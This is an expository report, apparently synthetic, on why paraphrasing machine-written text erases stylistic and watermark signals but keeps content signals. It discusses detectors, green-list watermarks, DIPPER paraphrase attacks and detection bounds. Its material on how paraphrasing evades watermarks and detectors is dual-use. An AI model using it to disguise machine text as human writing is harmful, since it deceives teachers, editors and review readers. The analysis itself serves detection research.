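# Why paraphrasing hides the style of machine-written text but not the signs in its content

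## What paraphrasing changes and what it keeps

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. LLMs now write reviews, essays, news copy and fiction, and teachers, editors and review sites often want to know whether a person or a model wrote a text. Detectors are programs that estimate this from the text alone. Anyone who wants to pass off machine text as human writing can make detection harder by asking a second model to paraphrase it.

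A paraphrase changes a text's wording and sentence structure and aims to keep its meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives an example in which "This text was written by a machine" becomes "This sentence has been generated artificially". The two sentences share only the word "This". Most of the meaning is kept, but "text" has been narrowed to "sentence", and the machine is now only implied by "artificially".

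If a paraphrase changes the words but keeps what they say, it should hide the signs of machine origin in the wording and leave those in the content. The clearest test case is text that a model composed from a plain request. Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that most definitions of "LLM-generated text" also include translations and paraphrases of human writing, while detectors learn mostly from the output of common, direct prompts.

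### Where the signs lie

Token statistics are the layer that no reader can see. They include watermarks, which are statistical patterns that someone places in a model's output so that others can test its origin later. *StylOch at PAN* (2025) describes a watermark as an imperceptible signature in the distribution of characters or words. Roughly, the test checks whether the tokens favoured by the watermark appear more often than expected. Machine-written text without a watermark can still be detectable because it is predictable, since a model tends to pick tokens that a similar model would also rate as likely. DetectGPT, one of the detectors that *StyleDecipher* (2025) surveys, makes small changes to a text and measures how its probability under a model shifts.

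Style, the layer that a careful reader can see, consists of vocabulary, syntax, punctuation and formatting. *SV-Detect* (2026) lists cues that a simple pattern search can count, including em-dashes, curly quotes, bold type, headers, connectives such as "Moreover" and "Furthermore", and polished words such as "utilizing" and "showcase". Style and token statistics together make up the surface signals. A style-based detector judges a text's origin mainly from these signals, whether it uses measured style features, token probabilities or a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and machine text.

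Content is what a text says, meaning its topic, claims, events and details, and the order it puts them in. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, defining a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, as opposed to the words that say it. Earlier studies summarised in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, kept strictly to the question while people drifted to other topics, and that human texts had more specific references and web links. These findings concern old models, but they are examples of ordinary signs that have little to do with phrasing.

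Some research on writing style counts part of a text's content as style. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) lists topics among the key features of stylometry, the measurement of writing style. A classifier can also mix style and content by accident. If one author writes mostly about football, a program meant to learn the author's style can do well by learning to recognize football, a problem that *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) calls entanglement. A trained classifier reads the whole text and can use any feature that helps, so calling it style-based is a guess about which features it relies on. Rewriting the text is one way to check that guess.

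### One restaurant, three reviews

Take an invented restaurant, Trattoria Lucia. A model that gets the name and a request for a positive review might write this:

> Nestled in the heart of the city, Trattoria Lucia offers a truly memorable dining experience. The pasta was cooked to perfection, the staff were warm and attentive, and the atmosphere was cozy yet elegant. Moreover, the menu showcases a delightful range of classic Italian dishes. Whether you are planning a romantic dinner or a family celebration, this restaurant is sure to impress.

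A full paraphrase of it:

> You'll remember a meal at Trattoria Lucia, right in the middle of town. They get the pasta just right, the staff are friendly and quick to help, and the room is both snug and smart. There's a good spread of Italian standards on the menu too. It won't let you down for a date night or a family do.

And a review by someone who went:

> I went on a Tuesday because Friday was full. They'd run out of the rabbit by eight, so I had the cacio e pepe, which was good but tiny for 19 euros. I'd avoid the table by the toilet because the door doesn't shut. The waiter forgot our bread twice and then took the coffees off the bill. I'd go back, but earlier.

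The paraphrase removes "Nestled", "Moreover" and "showcases", adds contractions, and breaks up the long balanced sentences. The two versions never share more than two words in a row, so very little would remain of a watermark based on the original choice of tokens. On style alone, the paraphrase is closer to the human review than to its source.

The paraphrase has almost the same content as the original. Both versions praise the location, the pasta, the staff, the room and the menu, and then recommend the place for couples and families. With the name changed, either could describe almost any Italian restaurant. Neither contains a fact that only a visitor would know, and a paraphraser that sticks to its source can't add one. The human review contains many such facts, including details about the rabbit, the door and the coffees.

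Rajendhran and colleagues found the same contrast in the ideas their detector scored as human or machine. Human writing had details that could alter the author's conclusion, such as a camera reviewer's note that a tripod blocks the hatch over the battery and memory card, while machine writing had details that could apply to any similar subject, such as a speaker's "premium audio fidelity". *MAiDE-up* (2024), a multilingual comparison of real and GPT-generated hotel reviews, reports a similar difference. The real reviews had more words like "reception", "bathroom" and "shower", and the generated ones had more about service and comfort. The generated English reviews also named cities more often, but a writer can name a city without having visited. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that machine reviews are slightly more positive than human ones and span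 a narrower range of emotion.

A missing detail may show only that the writer never visited the restaurant. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), a survey of deceptive writing, reports that fake reviews by crowdworkers also lack specifics, while fakes by expert human writers are informative and descriptive. Vagueness is therefore evidence about where the content came from, and it suggests a machine only because a model has never been to a restaurant. A model given the visitor's notes about the rabbit and the door would include those details, and its review would then have human ideas in machine prose. Signs in the content also may not be obvious to readers. In experiments that *Combat AI With AI* (2023) describes, people systematically failed to identify restaurant reviews by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

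The invented paraphrase is clean because its purpose is to illustrate, but paraphrases at scale can come close. Rajendhran and colleagues had a model paraphrase outlines of web documents, each outline a list of short descriptions of what the document says. Only 4.2% of the four-word runs in the outlines survived. The meaning stayed put: on a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction in a model's map of meanings, an outline and its paraphrase averaged 0.93, against 0.39 for unrelated outlines. In one of their examples, an op-ed on government bonds, "4.1% unemployment" became "joblessness at 4.1%". The words changed and the figure did not. (An outline has less style to lose than running prose does, so this is a friendly case.)

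### Signs on the border

Some signs are partly style and partly content. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared human short stories with stories that five models wrote from matching prompts. The machine stories conveyed emotion through bodily sensation 81% of the time, and the human stories 38%. For example, a model tends to describe a frightened character's tightening chest and cold sweat, where a person might write that the character felt afraid.

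Some signs are hard to classify as wording or content, such as an emotion shown through a bodily sensation. A paraphraser could turn "her chest tightened" into "a band closed around her ribs" and keep the sign. It could also write "she was frightened", which removes the sign even though a reader might accept it as the same meaning. Russell and colleagues classify a feature as style if readers can tell whether it is present only from the texture of the prose, and as content if it mainly concerns what the story contains and the phrasing is incidental. Under this rule, the density of sensory description counts as content. They also had a model rate how much each of their 304 features depends on style, and they left 47 out of the version meant to work without style. Another team could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere, which would have changed the figures a little.

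### What studies ask, and how they keep score

Some researchers try to determine whether a person or a model wrote a text. Others try to identify which model wrote it, sometimes with a human author as one of the options. Geng and Poibeau note that most research has been of the first kind.

A feature that separates machine text from human text may not identify which model wrote it, and vice versa. If every model wrote reviews with no facts from a visit, that habit would separate models from people but wouldn't help tell one model from another. If one chatbot gave long explanations and another gave short ones, while people did both, length would help identify the chatbot but do little to show that a chatbot was involved. Evidence that content signals survive paraphrasing in a which-model test is therefore only indirect evidence about telling human text from machine text.

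Classifier scores need to be compared with the chance level, the score that guessing would earn, which is 50% with two equally common sources and 20% with five. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to name which of five chatbots had written a text. When it worked from one-paragraph summaries of the texts, it was right 58.1% of the time, almost three times the chance level. With two sources, the same score would be barely better than guessing. The classifier also had to tell apart different sizes of the Qwen model. It was right 63.1% of the time with two sizes (14 and 32 billion parameters) and 59.8% with four. The 59.8% is the better result, because guessing would have earned 25% with four sizes and 50% with two.

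Plain accuracy also misleads when one class is much larger. Russell and colleagues had five machine stories for every human one, so a detector that answered "machine" every time would be right in 83% of cases and would have detected nothing. They report macro-F1 instead. For each class, precision is the share of the detector's picks that are correct, and recall is the share of the class that it finds. F1 combines the two:

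$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Without the style features, Russell and colleagues' classifier reached a macro-F1 of 93.2% at telling human stories from machine ones. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A detector that always answers "machine" gets about 45%, because its F1 is 91% on machine stories and zero on human ones. When the classifier had to identify which of six sources wrote a story, it reached 68.4%, where chance is 16.7%.

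Many detectors give a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. These are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, though many papers multiply by 100. The countable cues in *SV-Detect*, the em-dashes and connectives, alone reached 76 to 82 on one benchmark and 88 to 91 on another. A detector's AUROC depends on the texts it is tested on. Geng and Poibeau cite a test in which Binoculars, a detector that compares token probabilities, scored 55% on text from Claude and at least 88% on text from several other models.

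AUROC does not measure a detector's false positive rate, which matters a great deal to an accused student. To turn scores into verdicts, someone has to set a threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts wrongly flagged at that threshold. Rajendhran and colleagues set theirs so that the detector flags 1% of a set of human documents. At that rate, 10,000 honest essays would produce about 100 false accusations. Thresholds also matter in paraphrase tests. A rewrite can lower the scores of machine texts below a fixed threshold while leaving most of them above the scores of human texts. The AUROC then stays high, but the detector misses nearly all the machine texts.

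### Two ways the claim could fail

Surface signals might survive paraphrasing. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that paraphrases often redistribute the evidence of a watermark rather than eliminate it, so testing short stretches of text can find evidence that a single overall count misses. Paraphrasing might also replace the original signals with new ones of the same kind. According to *A Ship of Theseus* (2023), paraphrasing changes style much more than content, as this report's claim requires, but when an LLM does the paraphrasing, the text drifts towards that model's own style. This would mislead a detector that has to identify the original model, but it might not fool one that only has to determine whether a machine was involved.

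Paraphrasing can also change the content, by dropping a point, merging two, or adding something that sounds right. The paraphrasing experiments in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* capped the output at about 90% of the original length because people tend to shorten text when they paraphrase. These cuts may remove details as well as spare words. Additions are harder to spot. If the second model had changed Trattoria Lucia's "cozy" room to "eleven tables and a wood stove", the review would have gained invented details, and a detector that relies on missing specifics would have had less to find.

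## Why a rewrite that keeps the meaning keeps some signs of origin

Suppose for now that a paraphraser adds nothing and that a reader can recover the original's full meaning from the paraphrase. If people and models tend to say different things, the paraphrase must still contain some evidence of whether a person or a model wrote the original, because anyone who can guess the origin from the meaning can make the same guess from the paraphrase. Two measures from information theory, mutual information and total variation, make this exact.

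### The argument step by step

Let $T$ be a text, $O$ its origin (human or machine), $M$ its meaning and $T'$ a paraphrase of it. Meaning here includes all of the content and the order in which it appears.

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half of a pile of texts come from a machine, a reader who hasn't looked at them has one bit of uncertainty about the origin of each, as with a coin toss. The mutual information $I(O;M)$ between origin $O$ and meaning $M$ would be one bit if the meaning always revealed the origin, and zero if each meaning were equally common in human and machine texts.

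Processing a signal can't add information about where the signal came from. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, give the formal version, the data-processing inequality. In a chain of three variables where each depends only on the one before, the last can't hold more information about the first than the middle one does. This applies twice here. The paraphraser sees only the text, so $T'$ can't hold more information about the origin than $T$. The reader works out the meaning from the paraphrase alone, so $M$ can't hold more than $T'$. Together:

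$$I(O;M) \le I(O;T') \le I(O;T)$$

A text's wording adds evidence of its origin beyond what its meaning provides. An ideal paraphraser could remove all of that added evidence, but the evidence in the meaning would remain.

Total variation (TV) measures how far apart two groups are. Take every possible yes-or-no question about a text, and compare how often the answer is yes for machine texts and for human texts. The total variation is the largest difference, from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups that some question separates perfectly. Every question about the meaning is also a question about the paraphrase, since a reader can recover the meaning first and then answer. So the total variation between paraphrased machine and human texts is at least as large as the total variation between their meanings:

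$$TV(T'_{machine}, T'_{human}) \ge TV(M_{machine}, M_{human})$$

Suppose 60% of human restaurant reviews mention something that went wrong, and 30% of machine reviews do. The total variation distance between the meanings of human and machine reviews is then at least 0.3, and a faithful paraphrase of every review leaves the 30-point gap in place. Although this gap is easy to see between two large groups, it can be weak evidence about a single review, because it provides only about 0.07 bits of mutual information out of the one bit needed to settle the origin.

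The argument assumes that a reader can recover the meaning, which is plausible. When Rajendhran and colleagues paraphrased their outlines, 99.2% of the original items were closest in meaning to their own paraphrase, although a close match doesn't show that every detail survived. The argument also doesn't require the reader to recover the full meaning. If only one feature of the content differs between the groups, the reader has to recover only that feature.

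### Results of the same form in fairness research

The argument about paraphrase is reasoning from standard inequalities, but researchers in algorithmic fairness have published results with the same structure. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) study programs that turn people's records into features meant to predict an outcome without revealing a person's group, such as race or gender. They prove that if the outcome is more common in one group but is predicted equally often in both, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between the outcome's rates in the two groups.

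The same argument applies with the origin as the group, a mishap in the review as the outcome, and the paraphrase as the features. A rewrite that hid the origin completely would fail to keep the meaning, because a reader trying to tell from it whether the original mentioned a mishap would have error rates on human and machine reviews that add up to at least 30 percentage points.

A step in their proof also covers imperfect paraphrases. The remaining gap is at least the original gap minus the reader's error rates for both groups. If the reader makes errors on 10% of human reviews and 10% of machine reviews, at least 10 of the 30 points remain, even if every error narrows the gap.

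*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a stricter version, which requires features to look the same in both groups overall and also among cases with the same outcome. When the outcome is more common in one group, features that meet both conditions carry no signal about the outcome. A paraphrase that hid the origin in both ways would therefore give no clue whether the visit had gone wrong.

### What this allows a detector to do

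Whether a detector flags a text is itself a yes-or-no question. The share of machine texts that it catches therefore can't exceed its false positive rate by more than the total variation. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, add up this limit over all false positive rates and get a ceiling on the AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

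A total variation of 0.3 limits a detector's score to 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755, and a total variation of 0.8 limits it to 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.98. The theorem holds for any two distributions, so it applies to meanings as well as to texts. If the total variation between machine and human meanings were 0.3, no detector that used only the meaning could score above 0.755.

An upper bound on AUROC doesn't guarantee that any detector reaches it, so the claim that faithful paraphrases keep signs of their origin needs a lower bound. A detector based on the best single yes-or-no question about meaning has an AUROC of (1 + TV)/2, which is 0.65 for a total variation (TV) of 0.3 and 0.90 for 0.8. The best possible detector of meaning therefore has an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.755 in the first case, and between 0.90 and 0.98 in the second. The best possible detector of faithful paraphrases does at least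 as well, because those paraphrases keep the meaning.

If the mishap is the only difference between the restaurant reviews, the best detector scores 0.65, exactly the floor. This example is an exception to the claim by Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, that the best detector reaches the ceiling whatever the two distributions are.

Detection is harder when false accusations must be rare. With a total variation of 0.3 and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 31% of machine texts. A detector that uses only the mishap feature catches far fewer. Flagging every review without a mishap would flag 40% of human reviews, so to get down to 1% it has to flag only one in forty of these reviews, chosen at random. It then catches 1.75% of the machine reviews.

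### Why results on undetectable rewriting don't conflict with this

Sadasivan and colleagues use their theorem to argue that as models get better at imitating people, the total variation between machine and human text falls and reliable detection gets harder. They apply this argument to paraphrase too, but there they compare a paraphraser's versions of a passage with the versions people would write. All of these have similar meanings, so the comparison is almost entirely about wording.

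Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026), in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, prove that, under certain assumptions, repeated rewriting can bring machine text as close to human writing as one likes. In their model, every sentence has a list of allowed phrasings. Each step picks a sentence at random and redraws its phrasing from the list, using a language model's scores for the possible results. One number, estimated from human examples, controls how strongly the process favours high-scoring text.

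In the simplest case, where the sentences' scores don't affect one another, the distance from the target after $k$ attempts on a text of $n$ sentences is at most $ne^{-\tau k/n}$, where $\tau$ is the share of proposed changes that the process accepts. For 20 sentences with every change accepted, about 152 attempts bring the distance down to 0.01. If the process accepts half the changes, this takes about 304 attempts.

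The paper has no experiments, and the proof assumes that the same number describes human writing on every subject. A second version drops this assumption but requires human texts with the same content as the target. For content signals, it matters more that the process keeps the sentences in order and that every version of the text has to express the same ideas. Ponde and colleagues pair human and machine texts that answer the same prompt with the same intended response.

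People and models may choose different ideas to write about. Suppose a rewrite removed every difference in style, so that machine texts expressing a given set of ideas were indistinguishable from human texts expressing the same set. If machines still chose some sets of ideas more often than people did, the total variation between the two collections of texts would exactly equal the total variation between their ideas, because each text is assumed to express only one set of ideas. That is the lower limit for any rewrite that keeps the meaning.

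### How far apart the meanings are

The inequalities do not determine the size of the content gap, and if the gap is zero, they do not guarantee that any signs of origin survive a rewrite. The gap has to be measured, and later sections describe such measurements for stories and for the ideas in web documents.

A large gap can also come from a difference in topic alone. If the machine texts in a test were all restaurant reviews and the human texts were all match reports, recognizing the topic would be enough to tell them apart. A gap is evidence about origin in general only when both groups of texts cover the same topics or were written from the same prompts.

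The inequalities also guarantee only that a good test exists, not that anyone can build it. Sadasivan and colleagues discuss an extreme case, in which a test could in principle tell model output from human text almost perfectly because models choose their tokens with a pseudorandom number generator. Nobody could compute that test in a reasonable time without the generator's starting value. Differences in content are much easier to find, but a detector still has to learn them from examples.

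### What happens when the paraphrase loses content

Real paraphrases lose content. In an example from Sadasivan and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, rewrote a machine-written report on Ireland's under-19 women's football team five times. The first rewrite dropped the kick-off time. The third changed Ireland to Northern Ireland and the wins over Bulgaria and Greece to wins over Spain and Scotland. The fourth moved the match from Aberystwyth to Cardiff. Across all the passages the researchers tested with this model, raters gave one of the top two scores for keeping the content to 92% of first rewrites and 80% of fifth rewrites.

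Detection depends less on the facts than on the features that differ between human and machine texts. The fifth rewrite of the football report gets the team and the city wrong, but it still names a team, a city and several scores. A detector that looked for specific details would find about as many as before, although it would find errors if it also compared them with a record of the original.

A simple model shows how fast a content signal could fade. Suppose that each pass flips a yes-or-no feature with probability $e$, so that a review with a mishap loses it, or a review without one gains it. Polyanskiy and Wu give the shrinkage for a randomly flipped bit: total variation shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$ for $e$ up to one half. With $e = 0.1$ the factor is 0.8. The share of human reviews with a mishap falls from 60% to 58% after one pass, the share of machine reviews rises from 30% to 34%,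 and the 30-point gap becomes 24 points. After five passes it is about 10:

$$30 \times 0.8^5 \approx 9.8$$

Mutual information falls faster. Each pass multiplies it by at most $(1-2e)^2$, so when $e = 0.1$, at most 64% remains after one pass and at most 11% after five.

Paraphrasers probably lose details more often than they invent them. If each pass removed a mishap 20% of the time and never added one, the gap between the two groups would still shrink by the same factor of 0.8, but both groups would drift towards reviews in which nothing goes wrong rather than towards an even split.

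The assumption that every pass does the same damage is harder to defend. In *A Ship of Theseus*, most of the change in style came with the first paraphrase, and later passes changed little. If content behaved the same way, five passes would do less damage than the formula predicts. But *PADBen* (2025), a benchmark of paraphrase attacks on detectors, reports that small shifts in meaning add up over repeated passes. It also reports that human and machine texts move towards the same region of meaning, which is consistent with a shrinking gap between them.

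Sadasivan and colleagues also tested a detector that stores a model's outputs and searches them for a text similar in meaning to the one being checked. It caught almost all the machine texts after one rewrite but fewer than 60% after five. This detector has to match one particular text, so it is probably more sensitive to lost facts than a detector that looks for a general habit.

A 10-point gap is nearly useless for judging one review, since the AUROC from that feature alone would be 0.55. But if an account has posted a hundred reviews and they are independent, counting how many mention a mishap gives an AUROC of about 0.92. Chakraborty and colleagues prove more generally that the number of texts needed grows with the inverse square of the total variation. Cutting the gap from 30 points to 10 therefore requires about nine times as many texts. Sadasivan and colleagues object that the samples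 are often correlated, and that a teacher can't ask a student to write the same assignment many times.

### When only the machine texts go through the paraphraser

So far, human and machine texts have both gone through the same paraphraser. In practice, someone who wrote their own essay has little reason to disguise it, so the paraphraser may process only machine texts. The rule that paraphrasing can't add evidence of origin then fails, because it assumes both groups are treated alike. For example, if a model's output matched human writing perfectly and a paraphraser started every text with "Furthermore", paraphrasing only the machine texts would make them easy to detect. The meaning still sets a lower limit on the evidence of origin, as long as a reader can recover it from both the paraphrased and the untouched texts.

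Milder versions of this occur with real detectors. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) reports that paraphrasing made machine text harder for most detectors to identify, but that one detector, RankGen, classed paraphrases as machine-written more often than the originals.

Rajendhran and colleagues paraphrased the outlines of both human and machine documents, so the paraphraser's style was the same in both groups and couldn't help to tell them apart. Pangram 4, a detector based on prose, then rated almost every human document as AI, while their own detector, based on ideas, could still separate the two groups. If they had paraphrased only the machine documents, a high score could have come from the paraphraser's habits and would have been poor evidence that content signals survive.

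## What paraphrasing does to watermarks and style-based detectors

Because a paraphrase keeps a text's meaning, it preserves signs of origin in the content, but it need not preserve those in the wording. Paraphrasers remove some surface signals, leave others and add some of their own, so the effect on a detector depends on which signals it uses. Watermarks are the easiest case to analyze in theory, because people designed both the signal and the test for it.

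### How a green-list watermark works

According to Columbia Journalism Review, Anthropic's model Claude now adds a watermark to its text. Watermarks come in several designs, and Claude's may differ from the one described here. *A Robust Semantics-based Watermark for Large Language Models against Paraphrasing* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2023) explains this much-studied design before proposing a variant.

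Before the model picks each token, a program hashes the token or tokens just before it, turning them into a number by a fixed rule. The number seeds a random generator that puts a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list. The program then raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so the model picks them more often. Red tokens remain available, so the model can still write "Lucia" after "Trattoria" when "Lucia" is red.

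To test a text, a detector recreates the green list at each position and counts the tokens that are on their list. Someone who doesn't know the lists will hit them at a rate of about $\gamma$. For a text of $T$ tokens with $g$ green ones, the score is:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what we would expect by chance, and the denominator is the size of a typical chance fluctuation. Suppose the green list is half the vocabulary and 150 of a text's 200 tokens are green. We would expect 100 by chance, with a typical fluctuation of about 7.1, so the surplus of 50 gives a $z$ of 7.1. Fewer than one unmarked text in a trillion would score that high.

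Paraphrasing damages the pattern because a replacement word is on the green list only by chance. A word that the paraphraser kept may also no longer be on the list, because the detector draws a different list if the word before it has changed. Suppose the pattern survives in a fifth of the text and the rest is at chance. The expected green share is then 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 50% = 55%, or 110 tokens out of 200, and $z$ falls to 1.4. About one unmarked text in twelve would score as high, so it would be unfair to accuse a writer on that evidence.

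In a text of 1,600 tokens, the same 55% means 880 green tokens where chance predicts 800. A typical fluctuation is 20 tokens, so $z$ is 4.0, a score that only about one unmarked text in 30,000 would reach. The paraphrase weakened the watermark, but the extra length made up for it. However, the score grows in proportion to the surviving share of the pattern but only with the square root of the length, so if a fifth of the pattern survives, a text has to be 25 times as long to get back to its original score. For the 200-token text that means 5,000 tokens, which is normal for a dissertation chapter but far too long for a restaurant review.

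This assumes that the damage is spread evenly. If the paraphraser left one 40-token passage untouched and rewrote everything else, that passage would have about 30 green tokens and a $z$ of 3.2 on its own, even though the whole text scores 1.4. Testing short stretches can therefore find a watermark that the overall count misses. Testing many stretches also makes a high score by chance more likely, so the detector needs a stricter threshold.

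### DIPPER and the detectors of 2023

The best-known early measurements are in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, for which Krishna and colleagues built a paraphraser called DIPPER. They trained it on foreign novels with more than one English translation, treating two translators' versions of a paragraph as paraphrases of each other. They shuffled the sentences of one version and trained an 11-billion-parameter model to produce the other from it, using 6.3 million pairs. DIPPER therefore learned to rewrite whole paragraphs and reorder their content, while most earlier paraphrasers handled one sentence at a time. Users can set how much the words and the order change.

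Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each machine-written passage once and set every detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human texts. The passages were 300 tokens long. For text by GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the detectors caught these percentages:

| Detector | Original text | Lightest paraphrase | Heaviest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100.0 | 97.1 | 57.2 |
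| DetectGPT | 70.3 | 28.7 | 4.6 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6 | 19.2 | 14.8 |
| GPTZero | 13.9 | 9.1 | 1.2 |
| RankGen | 13.5 | 15.8 | 28.5 |

The heaviest paraphrases still scored 94.3 out of 100 on the researchers' measure of preserved meaning. DetectGPT's detection rate fell the most, as expected for a method that depends on the exact tokens being likely ones. The three detectors at the bottom had missed most of the machine text before anyone paraphrased it, so their results are weak evidence about paraphrasing. This problem is worse for GPT-3.5, the strongest model in the test. DetectGPT caught none of GPT-3.5's original text at a 1% false positive rate, and the researchers had to allow 20% false positives to get a measurable detection rate.

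The effect of paraphrasing also depended on the kind of text. When GPT-3.5 wrote long answers to questions instead of continuing Wikipedia articles, even the heaviest paraphrasing barely lowered the detection rate of OpenAI's classifier, from 40.5% to 38.1%.

The watermark result fits the arithmetic above. A 1% false positive rate corresponds to a threshold of about 2.3 on the $z$ scale. If a detector catches 57% of texts at that threshold, the average score across all the texts must be about 2.5. With the example watermark (half the vocabulary green, 75% green tokens before paraphrasing), a 300-token text would average 2.5 if the pattern survived in just under 30% of it. Texts four times as long would average about 5, and the detector would catch nearly all of them. The real watermark's settings may have been different, so the 30% is only a rough guide.

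### Searching for the meaning instead

Krishna and colleagues also proposed searching a database of a model's past outputs, kept by the company that runs the model, for a close match. Sadasivan and colleagues weakened this method with repeated rewriting. The search compares texts by either shared words or similarity in meaning. With 15 million texts in the database and a false positive rate of 1%, it found 97.3% of paraphrased texts based on books and 80.4% of those based on Wikipedia.

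The method is also not subject to the theoretical limit on detectors that Sadasivan and colleagues derived from the distance between human and machine text. That limit applies to detectors that examine only the text, whereas this method also searches a record of what the model wrote. It could still find a model's texts even if the model wrote exactly like a person.

The search can find only stored outputs, so it misses text from a model on someone's own computer or from a company that keeps no records. As the store grows, honest writers' work is more likely to resemble something in it by accident, so the threshold has to rise.

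A match also doesn't show who had the ideas. If the visitor to Trattoria Lucia asked a chatbot to tidy up her notes about the rabbit and the door, the chatbot's version would be added to the store. A search would then correctly match her published review to a machine output, even though everything in the review came from her visit.

### Watermarks keyed to meaning

One way to protect a watermark against paraphrasing is to make its lists depend on the meaning of the preceding text instead of the exact words. Ren and colleagues did this with SemaMark, which averages the model's numerical representations of the last several tokens, giving more weight to the nearest ones, and uses the result to choose the green list.

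Using the representation itself as the seed doesn't work, because even a faithful paraphrase moves it slightly, and the random generator produces an entirely different list for a slightly different seed. SemaMark therefore reduces the representation to a point on a circle and divides the circle into equal sections. All points in a section give the same list, so a small shift usually changes nothing, though a point near a boundary can still cross it. To allow for this, the detector also tries lining up the lists with the text a few tokens earlier or later and keeps the highest score. Keeping the highest score also raises the scores of unmarked texts, so the researchers had to recalibrate the test.

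Wide sections tolerate more rewording, but they also make the same green lists recur often, so the lists are easier to work out by counting words. The researchers trained the component that places points on the circle to spread them evenly, so that the text would use all of the lists.

The results support the idea only weakly. On GPT-3.5 paraphrases of text from OPT-2.7B, a small open model, SemaMark had an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.903 for a standard hash-based watermark. After translation into another language and back, the scores were 0.969 and 0.909. But a third design, which uses neither hashed words nor meaning, scored 0.939 on the GPT-3.5 paraphrases, practically the same as SemaMark. On DIPPER's paraphrases every watermark scored above 0.97, and with a larger OPT model the standard one scored slightly higher than SemaMark.

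AUROC is a more lenient measure than the 57.2% detection rate in Krishna and colleagues' test, so these scores can't be compared with it directly. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.903 means catching about 31% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, and 0.941 means catching about 45%. By the same calculation, a watermark that catches 57% has an AUROC of about 0.96. Keying the lists to meaning may therefore help more in practice than the difference in AUROC implies, and the remaining losses are also larger than they appear.

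SemaMark is only partly a content signal. It uses meaning to choose the list of green words, but the evidence is still the choice of particular words. When a paraphraser replaces a green word, the replacement is green only by chance, whichever list applies. SemaMark preserves the evidence in words that the paraphraser keeps while changing their neighbours. A paraphraser that replaced every word would erase this watermark too.

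### Whose style a paraphrase has

Unlike a watermark, ordinary style has no key or built-in test, so researchers have to train classifiers and test them on rewritten text. In *A Ship of Theseus* (2023), Tripto and colleagues collected human texts from seven datasets, including news, stories and restaurant reviews, and had six language models continue the first 30 words of each. They then ran all the versions through a paraphraser three times in a row and tested whether classifiers could identify the source of the original, either human or one of the six models.

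Classifiers were tested on identifying which of seven sources wrote a text, where guessing would be right about 14% of the time. On unparaphrased text, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT had a macro-F1 of 0.77, and a classifier built on measured style features had 0.71. One paraphrase by ChatGPT cut these to 0.33 and 0.32. A simpler classifier that weighs how often words and short phrases occur fell from 0.61 to 0.35, so the weakest of the three became the strongest. The researchers take this as a sign that paraphrasing mainly changes style and keeps content. The evidence for this is weak, because the lead is only 0.02, word counts depend on vocabulary as well as subject matter, and all seven sources were continuing the same openings, so the topic alone couldn't identify the source.

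The classifier's mistakes are better evidence. BERT mostly attributed paraphrased text to the paraphraser, whether that was ChatGPT or Google's PaLM 2. The researchers then rescored the answers, counting the paraphraser as the correct author. On news articles paraphrased by ChatGPT, the score was 0.65, not far below the 0.72 on unparaphrased text, and it stayed at about 0.65 through two more passes. When the original source counted as correct, the score fell to 0.26 after the first pass and to 0.22 after two more. So the classifier could still recognize style, but it recognized the style of the last model to rewrite the text.

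When DIPPER did the paraphrasing, the errors were spread more evenly across the sources. DIPPER wasn't one of the seven options, so the classifier had no label for its style and had to pick another.

Paraphrasing also makes people's own writing styles harder to recognize. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained programs to identify individual authors, then had an AI assistant rewrite the texts for clarity and professionalism. The texts were personal blogs by 50 authors, work emails by 20 employees of the energy company Enron, and news articles by 25 Reuters journalists, all written before modern AI. Before the rewriting, a program that used short sequences of characters and words matched 81% of the blog posts, 93.8% of the emails and 91% of the news articles to the right author. Afterward, its accuracy fell by 38.5 percentage points on blogs, 28.7 on emails and 10 on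 news.

A second program, a neural network called LUAR that other researchers had trained to represent authorship, lost more accuracy on personal writing. Its accuracy fell from 81.5% to 15% on blogs and from 71.3% to about 19% on emails. Both results are still above chance (2% and 5%), so the rewrites kept some clues to the author. On news, accuracy went from 71% to 70%, a change too small to distinguish from noise. Malik and Awan attribute this to Reuters journalists each covering a fixed beat, so the topic identifies the author even after a rewrite.

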